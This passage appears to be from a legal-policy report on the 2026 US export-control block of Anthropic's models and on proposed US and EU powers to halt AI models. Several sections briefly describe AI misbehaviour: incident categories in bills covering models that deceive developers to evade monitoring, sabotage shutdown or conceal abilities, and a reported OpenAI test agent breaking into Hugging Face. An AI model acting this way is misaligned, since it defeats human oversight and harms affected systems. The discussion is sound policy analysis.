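The statute also requires the secretary to consider the destination countries and the likely uses and users when setting the level of control. The order treated Canada the same as Russia and shows little sign that the secretary considered these factors.

Section 744.22 requires no prior identification. It lets the bureau require a licence for any item under its rules when there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and the countries in two further groups, which include Iran and North Korea. Under the rule's narrow definition of military-intelligence use, the item must help to develop, run or maintain military or related equipment in support of an intelligence arm of the armed forces,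 so a general fear of foreign hackers is not enough to require a licence.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Both find the order's scope strange because it covered the world, while the rule concerns a short list of countries.

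Commerce's best argument for that scope is that the rule covers "diversion" as well as direct use. A Russian military hacker would not open an account from Moscow under his own name, and a company that can't tell Americans from Canadians is unlikely to spot a Russian posing as either. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service that an army might find useful, which would leave the list of countries with little effect.

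### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Both provisions apply only if something is exported or transferred. When someone in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and the user receives only the answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". It also covers deemed exports, in which a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might claim Anthropic was exporting: the weights, access to the running model, and the model's answers.

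**The weights.** This is the easiest claim to defend, since the weights are the technology itself. But a control on them would mainly apply to Anthropic's foreign employees, including, as Rozenshtein observed, some of the researchers who might be needed to fix the flaw.

The department once had a published control of this kind. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, put model weights on the control list. The *Harvard Law Review* essay says the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the department was not applying the rule when it sent Anthropic a private order that went further. The rule covered weights, not the use of a model over the internet, so it would not have settled the argument about Fable 5's users even if it had been in full force.

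On access, the department has to contend with its own past advice. It has issued three advisory opinions in response to companies' questions about cloud computing, in which customers use programs or computing power on someone else's machines. The first came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) describes the second, from 2011, and the third is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014).

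| Year | Question | Answer | What the bureau left open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Do the export rules cover a company that rents out computing power over the internet? | No, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It need not ask customers' nationality. | Software or manuals that the company sends along with the service may be covered |
| 2011 | Does a cloud company need deemed-export licences for foreign staff who maintain its systems? | No | Release of controlled technology to any other foreign national |
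| 2014 | Does a company export a program when foreign customers use it in the cloud without downloading it? | No | There "may be export of technology" |

Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that they are still on the bureau's website. The opinions are a serious obstacle for Commerce, especially the 2009 advice about nationality, since Anthropic shut down its models because it couldn't determine its users' nationality.

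They don't settle the matter, though. The customers in the 2009 opinion ran their own programs on rented machines, and the provider couldn't see what they were doing, whereas Anthropic supplies the program, which composes new information for the user. The 2014 case is closer, but there the bureau said that technology might still leave the country even if software did not. Advisory opinions also have limited force. The 2009 one says that different facts might lead to different obligations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* provides that nobody may treat such an opinion as a determination that an item falls under the rules. But a court would probably want to know why the department had changed a position it had held since 2009, and none of the published accounts of Lutnick's letter mentions a reason.

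For foreign nationals inside the United States, the question is whether letting someone use a model "releases" its technology. When the bureau defined that word in 2016, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology, as Akin Gump's *Export Control Reform Offers Revisions to Key Terms* noted. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code, so the *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release.

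Commerce could reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Repeated access may therefore reveal much of what makes the model valuable. Anthropic would have difficulty dismissing this argument because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek were distilling its own models.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can recover source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, a chat with a model shouldn't count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible. The analogy is good, but it helps only with users inside the United States, because the exclusion applies only to deemed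 exports. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting it.

Distillation also takes a massive number of questions. The risk of it might justify limits on heavy or suspicious use, but it hardly explains a ban on a foreign student who asks a few questions a day.

Rozenshtein's third possibility is that the model's answers are the exports. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. The rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so if Fable 5 explained to someone abroad how to build a controlled hacking tool, that explanation might itself be an export. A theory like this may well be sound, but Lutnick's order named the models, not particular answers, and Mayer Brown notes that he didn't identify any controlled item that the models' information was needed for. The theory also covers only dangerous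 answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not hold those answers back, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House passed in January 2026, would let the bureau regulate remote access to items under its rules. It was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote on 30 June. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover remote access. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and a vote by one house in 2026 is only weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. If the bill became law, it would give Commerce a much firmer basis for a future order against a hosted model, though the department would still need to show that the model was a controlled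 item.

Anthropic might have had another defence, because the export rules don't apply to published software. The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that a model as widely available as Fable 5 might qualify. But the main argument against the order is that using a model doesn't give anyone the software, and if that is right, it is hard to argue that Anthropic published the software by letting people use it.

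Other legal routes had problems too. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which raises free-speech questions. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach within export law. Officials could first identify the technical features that concern them, then publish a temporary control that every developer could read. The control would go in a category the bureau keeps for items it has not yet classified.

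The order's legal basis was probably strongest for foreign employees who handled the weights and weakest for ordinary users, the people it most affected. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The *Harvard Law Review* essay, written with access to the letter's text, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain", which seems the better description.

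### How the block ended

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Its technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued almost daily. A customer, not Anthropic, sued on 23 June.

Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, in a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, more than 100 US companies and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. The letter let Anthropic give the model without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. The 12 June order stayed in force for everyone else, and Fable 5 remained blocked. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return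 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to catch the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine programming. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

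Anthropic also made promises about the future. It said it would give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as to their safeguards, and would report significant bypasses quickly. It would set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass, which would take account of:

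- how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find it

A scale like this might have helped in June, when officials and Anthropic had the same finding but no agreed way to rate its severity. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would have scored low on at least the first measure.

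Outsiders can't tell which of these steps persuaded Lutnick. Commerce published no criteria for lifting the order and no finding that the repair was sufficient. In August five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) complained that the two sides had settled the matter "outside of public view". They asked the administration how it decides to impose, narrow or lift such restrictions, and how a company can offer technical evidence or appeal. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the department, had correctly predicted that better safeguards and testing would probably end the dispute. But he warned in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that no technical fix is permanent, so the next bypass could raise the same problem.

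The settlement did not entirely restore Anthropic's freedom either. After the controls ended, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which further Glasswing partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence to add them. Commerce gave up none of the powers it had claimed. When Kessler was asked in July what would make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

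## How proposed US laws would block a model and hear appeals

When Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter in June, it could not request a hearing, and the order had no end date. Several bills in Congress, none of which is law, would give the government a power designed for stopping AI models and give developers a set procedure for responding.

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records no action beyond the bill's referral to two committees that day. Soon after an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language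 in FRONTIER Act*. In mid-September, Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The bill may not survive in its current form. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The changes reported so far concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help to build their successors, not the emergency orders described below. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but their 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate are well short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President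 Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

### Licences for auditors

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors, which it calls "independent verification organizations", but would not require developers to get permission for a model. To get a licence, an auditor would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh those risks.

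An unfavorable audit report does not stop a release. The developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will do about the recommended corrections, and the auditor has seven more days to say whether that response is adequate. The bill sets no penalty for failing to make a correction, although the Commerce Department could write rules requiring some corrections. The auditor cannot order a halt itself. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who can then order one.

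Large developers would also have to file a statement naming their owners and contacts before they could develop, release or operate a frontier model. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day. The bill gives officials no express power to reject a statement.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* likewise complains that officials would receive a lot of information but could act only on large events. It points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Commerce would hear of that deception within 72 hours but could not order a halt unless the larger test below was also met.

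### Finding an imminent catastrophic risk

Section 8 of the bill lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

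- giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself need not be imminent. A model already on sale that could foreseeably help someone build a weapon in two years' time arguably presents such a risk today. Judges might expect more urgency before the secretary uses a power labelled "emergency", but the secretary would have a good argument based on the bill's wording.

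This definition would have only partly supported Anthropic's main argument in the dispute over Fable 5, which was that other public models could find the same software flaws. The weapons clause would help the company because it covers only assistance that is "not publicly available". But a separate exclusion for public information applies only when people can get the information from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Commerce could therefore argue that a rival model's ability to give the same answer is no defence. Anthropic's claim that the flaws were already known would be a stronger defence.

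The secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must first apply them to the model in a technical assessment. Section 8 does not require the department to publish methods, and if it has published none, the secretary can make the finding without this assessment. The secretary must also consult a new under secretary for AI security, who cannot veto the decision.

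An order must name the model, describe the conduct that creates the danger, set a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting the order. If a repair would remove the danger, the order must describe it. The secretary can restrict particular users, uses or means of access, or forbid release without a particular safeguard. In the invented case of Ashgrove's model Wren, an order could have let hospital security teams stay connected to Wren.

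The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. It also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, which might include a cloud company that hosts the model. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, the order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so Ashgrove could not retrain Wren slightly and release it under a new name.

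### From provisional order to final order

The secretary begins with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer should first get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard. The bill sets no minimum time for any of these steps. If the danger is too pressing to wait for them, the secretary may skip them, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

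A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. It ends sooner if a final order replaces it, or seven days after the secretary decides the developer's request for a hearing. The secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after making the full written finding. If the developer requested a hearing in time, the secretary must decide that request first. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary may renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding on current facts.

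Suppose Commerce had used this power against Wren, and Ashgrove waited until the last day to ask for a hearing:

| Date | Day | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 March | 0 | Ashgrove receives the provisional order and turns Wren off |
| 22 March | 10 | Ashgrove applies for a hearing on the last permitted day |
| 21 April | 40 | The secretary's decision is due, 30 days after the application |
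| 25 April | 44 | The secretary issues a final order, and Ashgrove can go to court |
| 26 April | 45 | The provisional order would have lapsed today without a final order |
| 24 July | 134 | The final order lapses unless the secretary has renewed it |

If Ashgrove applied sooner, on 13 March, the decision would be due on 12 April and the provisional order would lapse by 19 April, a week earlier. If it didn't apply at all, the secretary could issue a final order as soon as the ten days were up. Ashgrove could then go to court sooner, but it could not force the secretary to issue the order, and it would have given up its chance to see the government's evidence at a hearing.

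The 45-day limit seriously constrains the government. If Commerce let 26 April pass without a final order, Wren could go back on sale. The secretary could not then issue a final order, because that requires a provisional order to be in force, and could issue another provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

Ashgrove can also apply to have all or part of the order rescinded, or cancelled. The secretary must rescind it once its stated conditions are met, or once lifting it would no longer create an imminent catastrophic risk, and must answer the application within 14 days. If Ashgrove demonstrated its repair and applied on 2 April, it should hear by 16 April, five days before the hearing decision was due. This may well be the better route for a fault that a company can fix. But the bill sets no consequence for a late answer, and the secretary may dismiss a second application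 without further consideration unless it is based largely on something new.

### The hearing and the courts

At the hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. The bill states no exception for classified material, which would be a big change from the voluntary review, where the benchmarks are secret. The hearing's weakness is that the secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified and chooses the officer who conducts it.

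No court may review or suspend a provisional order until there is a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. The exception seems not to cover a challenge to one particular order, such as a claim that the secretary was punishing a company for criticising the government, so that challenge would have to wait for the final order. A judge might read the exception more broadly.

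If a provisional order lapses or the secretary lifts it, and no final order follows, the developer never gets the court review that the bill provides. The June block on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, could have begun and ended as a provisional order under section 8, without a court reviewing whether the evidence supported it. The public might not see the order either, because the secretary has to publish only final orders, renewals and rescissions.

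The secretary would have to send every order to four congressional committees within three days, with the reasons and any technical assessment, and notify them within seven days of an order ending. The committees would also receive a report on all uses of the power at least twice a year, but they would have no power to cancel an order.

After a final order, the developer can sue only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for its judgment. Either side then has 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the capital.

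Suing does not suspend the order, and the rule on stays, which suspend an order while a case is pending, looks unusually strict. Ordinarily, a company can get a stay by showing, among other things, that it will probably win. Under section 8, the court may suspend a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. A judge who thought Ashgrove would probably win, but had not yet decided the case, would seem unable to suspend the order.

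Disobeying the order in the meantime would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order, or directed someone else to, would face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general could get an injunction without proving irreparable harm. The bill also bars companies from arguing in enforcement cases that the final order was invalid, so they couldn't wait to be sued before challenging it.

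### Could officials avoid section 8?

Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk only by using section 8. No other statute would authorize such a limit unless it expressly referred to section 8. If officials used another law for that purpose, their action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

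The weak point of the exclusivity clause is the word "ground". Lutnick's June letter gave two grounds, emerging technology and foreign military intelligence, and neither depends on more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Government lawyers defending a similar letter would argue that the clause did not apply because the letter concerned who could have the technology.

A developer could reply that officials cannot escape the clause by adding a second reason, because it applies when catastrophic risk is even a "substantial part" of the ground. In June, Anthropic could have pointed to David Sacks's comparison of the Fable 5 bypass to a working cyber weapon. But Sacks no longer held his White House post, and a court would want to know what Lutnick himself was worried about. The government would hold much of that evidence, and some of it would be secret.

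So officials could probably avoid section 8 by citing a different ground, most easily when the danger was smaller. Suppose Commerce expected a flaw in Wren to cause $300 million of damage and no injuries. That is too little for an emergency order, so the exclusivity clause wouldn't apply either, and Commerce could try an export-control letter with no hearing and no expiry date. Wren's developer would then have less protection than the developer of a more dangerous model. An official who doubted that the evidence could meet the test for an emergency order would also have a reason to describe the danger as modest or foreign.

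Congress could close this gap by making the clause cover any federal action whose effect is to take a model away from the public. That would also cover sanctions, privacy orders and ordinary export enforcement, which nobody would expect to require a finding of mass casualties. A narrower fix would apply section 8's hearing and time limits to any order that names a single model, whatever reason officials give.

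The bill would be even harder to apply to informal requests. The White House's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 was arguably an action with the "effect" of restricting a release, but making it unenforceable would have changed little because nobody was enforcing it. Under the bill, OpenAI could have asked a court to declare the request unlawful, though this would have meant suing officials whose cooperation it wanted. The bill lets only the targeted developer bring such a suit, so a customer like the one that sued over Fable 5 could not.

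### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in committee in late November, and Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before this Congress ended.

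The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary could order them to use it only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
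- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Officials can act only after an incident, but the incident can be far smaller than the FRONTIER Act requires. Only one of the four kinds of incident involves death or economic loss. Amazon's report about Fable 5 could not have led to an order, because researchers had shown what they could make the model do but no incident had followed.

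The bill does not count incidents during structured testing, which makes it doubtful that it would cover the Hugging Face break-in. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. One could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's computers, but OpenAI still had not released the model.

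A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's daily maximum, but the bill contains no prison terms.

The company has 48 hours to petition the secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary must decide within five days. Under the bill, no decision counts as a refusal, so the company has its answer by the seventh day. It can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order, and the text doesn't require it to wait for the secretary's decision first. Ashgrove could go to court the day after the order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it might wait more than six weeks.

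An order under the Kill Switch Act has no expiry date, and the bill contains no procedure for lifting one. If Ashgrove needed 70 days to repair Wren, both of its deadlines would pass before it finished. It could ask the department to reconsider, but the department would have no duty to answer. The Kill Switch Act is probably the better bill for a company that thinks an order was wrong from the start, but a company that accepts the order and needs time to fix its model would be much better off under the FRONTIER Act.

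The two bills would also work poorly together if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would recognise another shutdown power only if the law creating it referred expressly to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A Kill Switch Act order that responded to a past incident might still be valid, but the clause appears to forbid one meant to prevent a second, much larger incident.

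### A ban on release without testing

Both House bills leave a developer free to release a model until an official intervenes. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would instead bar anyone from releasing an advanced AI system, by hosted access or as open weights, without taking part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for the programme, which might include the model's code, training data and weights. The fine for breaking these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on 29 September 2025.

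This is the only actual bar on release in the three bills, but a developer can get past it by cooperating. The department must give the developer a formal report on the risks it found. The bill sets no score for a model to reach and gives the department no power to refuse a model because of its results, so a company whose model did very badly could apparently release it the next day.

The bill does not define "participate". If the department decided that participation lasts until testing is complete, the developer could not release the model until then, however long the testing took. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and provides no appeal, so the developer could rely only on the general law against unreasonable delay. The ban would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Read literally, the bill would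 prevent anyone from lawfully releasing an advanced model in the meantime.

Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme mainly to gather evidence. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. A later Congress could turn this ban into an actual requirement for approval before deployment.

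In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a newer, much blunter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress had created a federal safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Congress itself would impose the block, so a developer would have no individual decision to appeal, except perhaps a finding that its model fell within the definition.

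### When the agency misses its deadline

OpenAI has proposed the opposite rule for when officials don't respond in time. Its policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of Trump's June order, is a company's proposal, not a bill. Under it, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, within a period fixed by law. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI ran out of time because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could release the model without penalty.

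Khan (2026) reviewed the proposal in a commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She objects that automatic permission "inverts the usual precautionary logic", because a model is released precisely when CAISI is too busy to examine it. She sees value in not putting a single government censor between a company and its users, but thinks automatic permission would make releases less safe. She suggests instead matching CAISI's funding to its workload, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

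The objection is good, but automatic permission does less harm here than it would under a licensing law, because CAISI could not have stopped the model anyway. A missed deadline means some delay and less information for the public, but the deadline prevents an indefinite wait for tests to finish.

A bigger weakness is that a developer could help cause the delay. If the period began when the company announced a model, the company could give CAISI access late and let the time run out, and "other constraints" is broad enough to excuse that. Congress would need to start the period only once CAISI had everything it needed. Khan's extension would also need a limit, because repeated extensions would bring back the indefinite wait.

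The Kill Switch Act and OpenAI's paper treat silence differently partly because they deal with different situations. The Act applies after officials have determined that something went wrong, and it would be strange if a dangerous model became available again because someone missed a five-day deadline. OpenAI's rule applies to a model that nobody has yet found dangerous.

Each rule also changes how an agency behaves. If silence means refusal, the agency loses nothing by ignoring a petition, and the company gets no reasons to challenge in court. The Kill Switch Act does not require the secretary to give reasons with the original order either. But the company at least knows when its petition is no longer pending. If silence means permission, the agency has to set priorities and hurry. When it also has the power to refuse, it may do so hastily just to meet the deadline.

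Under the FRONTIER Act, the effect of the secretary's failure to act depends on which decision is pending. If the secretary never decides on a hearing, the provisional order still ends on day 45. A final order ends after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. If the secretary doesn't respond to an application for rescission, the order stays in place until it would have expired anyway. This seems the best of the three arrangements for an emergency power, because officials can block a model immediately on thin evidence but must take further action to keep it blocked. Its main defect is that no one outside the Commerce Department ever has to judge whether the first 45 days were justified.

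| | Trigger | Duration | If officials stay silent | Appeal | Stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (bill) | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | The order lapses | Hearing before the secretary; courts hear only certain constitutional claims | None from a court, except on those claims |
| FRONTIER Act, final order (bill) | Full written finding of the same risk | 90 days, renewable | The order lapses | District court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | Only if the court finds the order unlawful |
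| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already occurred | No expiry date | The petition fails after five days | Petition within 48 hours; D.C. Circuit within 60 days | A petition does not suspend the order; no rule for the court |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Release without taking part in testing | Until the developer complies; the programme ends after seven years | Unclear, because the bill sets no deadline | None in the bill | None in the bill |
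| OpenAI's framework (proposal) | Planned release of a highly capable model | Until the evaluation ends or its deadline passes | The developer may release | None proposed | None proposed |

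## Powers to refuse or withdraw models in the European Union, China and US states

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to order a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the European market. The US Congress is still debating such a power. China requires companies to put public chatbots through a government review before launch. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none of them gives officials an express power to stop a release.

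### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. They must document their models and summarise their training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers to public health, security and the like. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model. They don't have to wait for a reply before releasing it.

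These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now investigate developers, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Suppose Ashgrove, the invented company, sells access to its model Wren in Europe. The Commission's AI Office would probably start by requesting documents under Article 91. If these did not show whether Ashgrove was complying, or if the office wanted to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 would let it test Wren or appoint independent experts to do so. Before any testing, the office must consult a board of member-state representatives, but the board has no veto. Ashgrove would have to give access through an API or other technical means,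 which can include source code.

Article 93 lets the European Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about one, or to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The text attaches the condition about an evaluation only to the second measure. Read literally, it would let the Commission order a withdrawal without testing the model. A court would probably expect more, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and withdrawing a product across the EU over incomplete paperwork would be hard to defend.

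Developers must comply with these measures, although the Act calls them "requests". Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one, or that refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore face a fine of €1.2 billion. Unlike the US bills, Article 101 sets no daily penalty. A very rich company might decide to keep selling its model and pay the fine, though it would risk further fines and damage to its standing with every other European regulator.

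Ashgrove could comply with a withdrawal order by closing Wren to users in the EU while still serving everyone else. Even a recall order would have little effect on weights Ashgrove had already published.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to settle with a developer. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This process is more formal than the private talks that ended the Commerce Department's June order. But the Commission does not have to open a dialogue or accept an offer. Article 93 also has no rule on when the Commission may reopen a closed case, for example after someone finds a new way past the model's safeguards.

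### Amendments and use so far

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act adopted in 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before the package was adopted, found that the delay would not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which marks the Omnibus changes, shows none in Article 93.

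The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model in any public case yet. Its AI Office had spent the previous year in technical discussions with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice, and may well prefer to continue that way. It may also lack the staff for many confrontations. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Lawfare, judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

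The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, after sexualised fake images made with X's chatbot Grok appeared on the platform. When a model is part of a very large online platform, officials may find it easier to act against the platform than against the model.

### Challenging the Commission in court

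A recital in the AI Act gives developers dealing with the Commission the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks (Springlex, 2024). That article requires an authority to state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company what remedies it has. The authority must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. In that case, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review its decision.

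After that, Ashgrove would have to go to court. The European Parliament and the member states can object to some of the Commission's general rules under the Act, but not to an order about one model. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a company ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. The company has two months from notification to file, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, broke EU law or misused its powers. The Commission might object that a "request" cannot be challenged, but that argument looks weak because EU courts review acts with binding legal effects, and a company that ignores this request can be fined.

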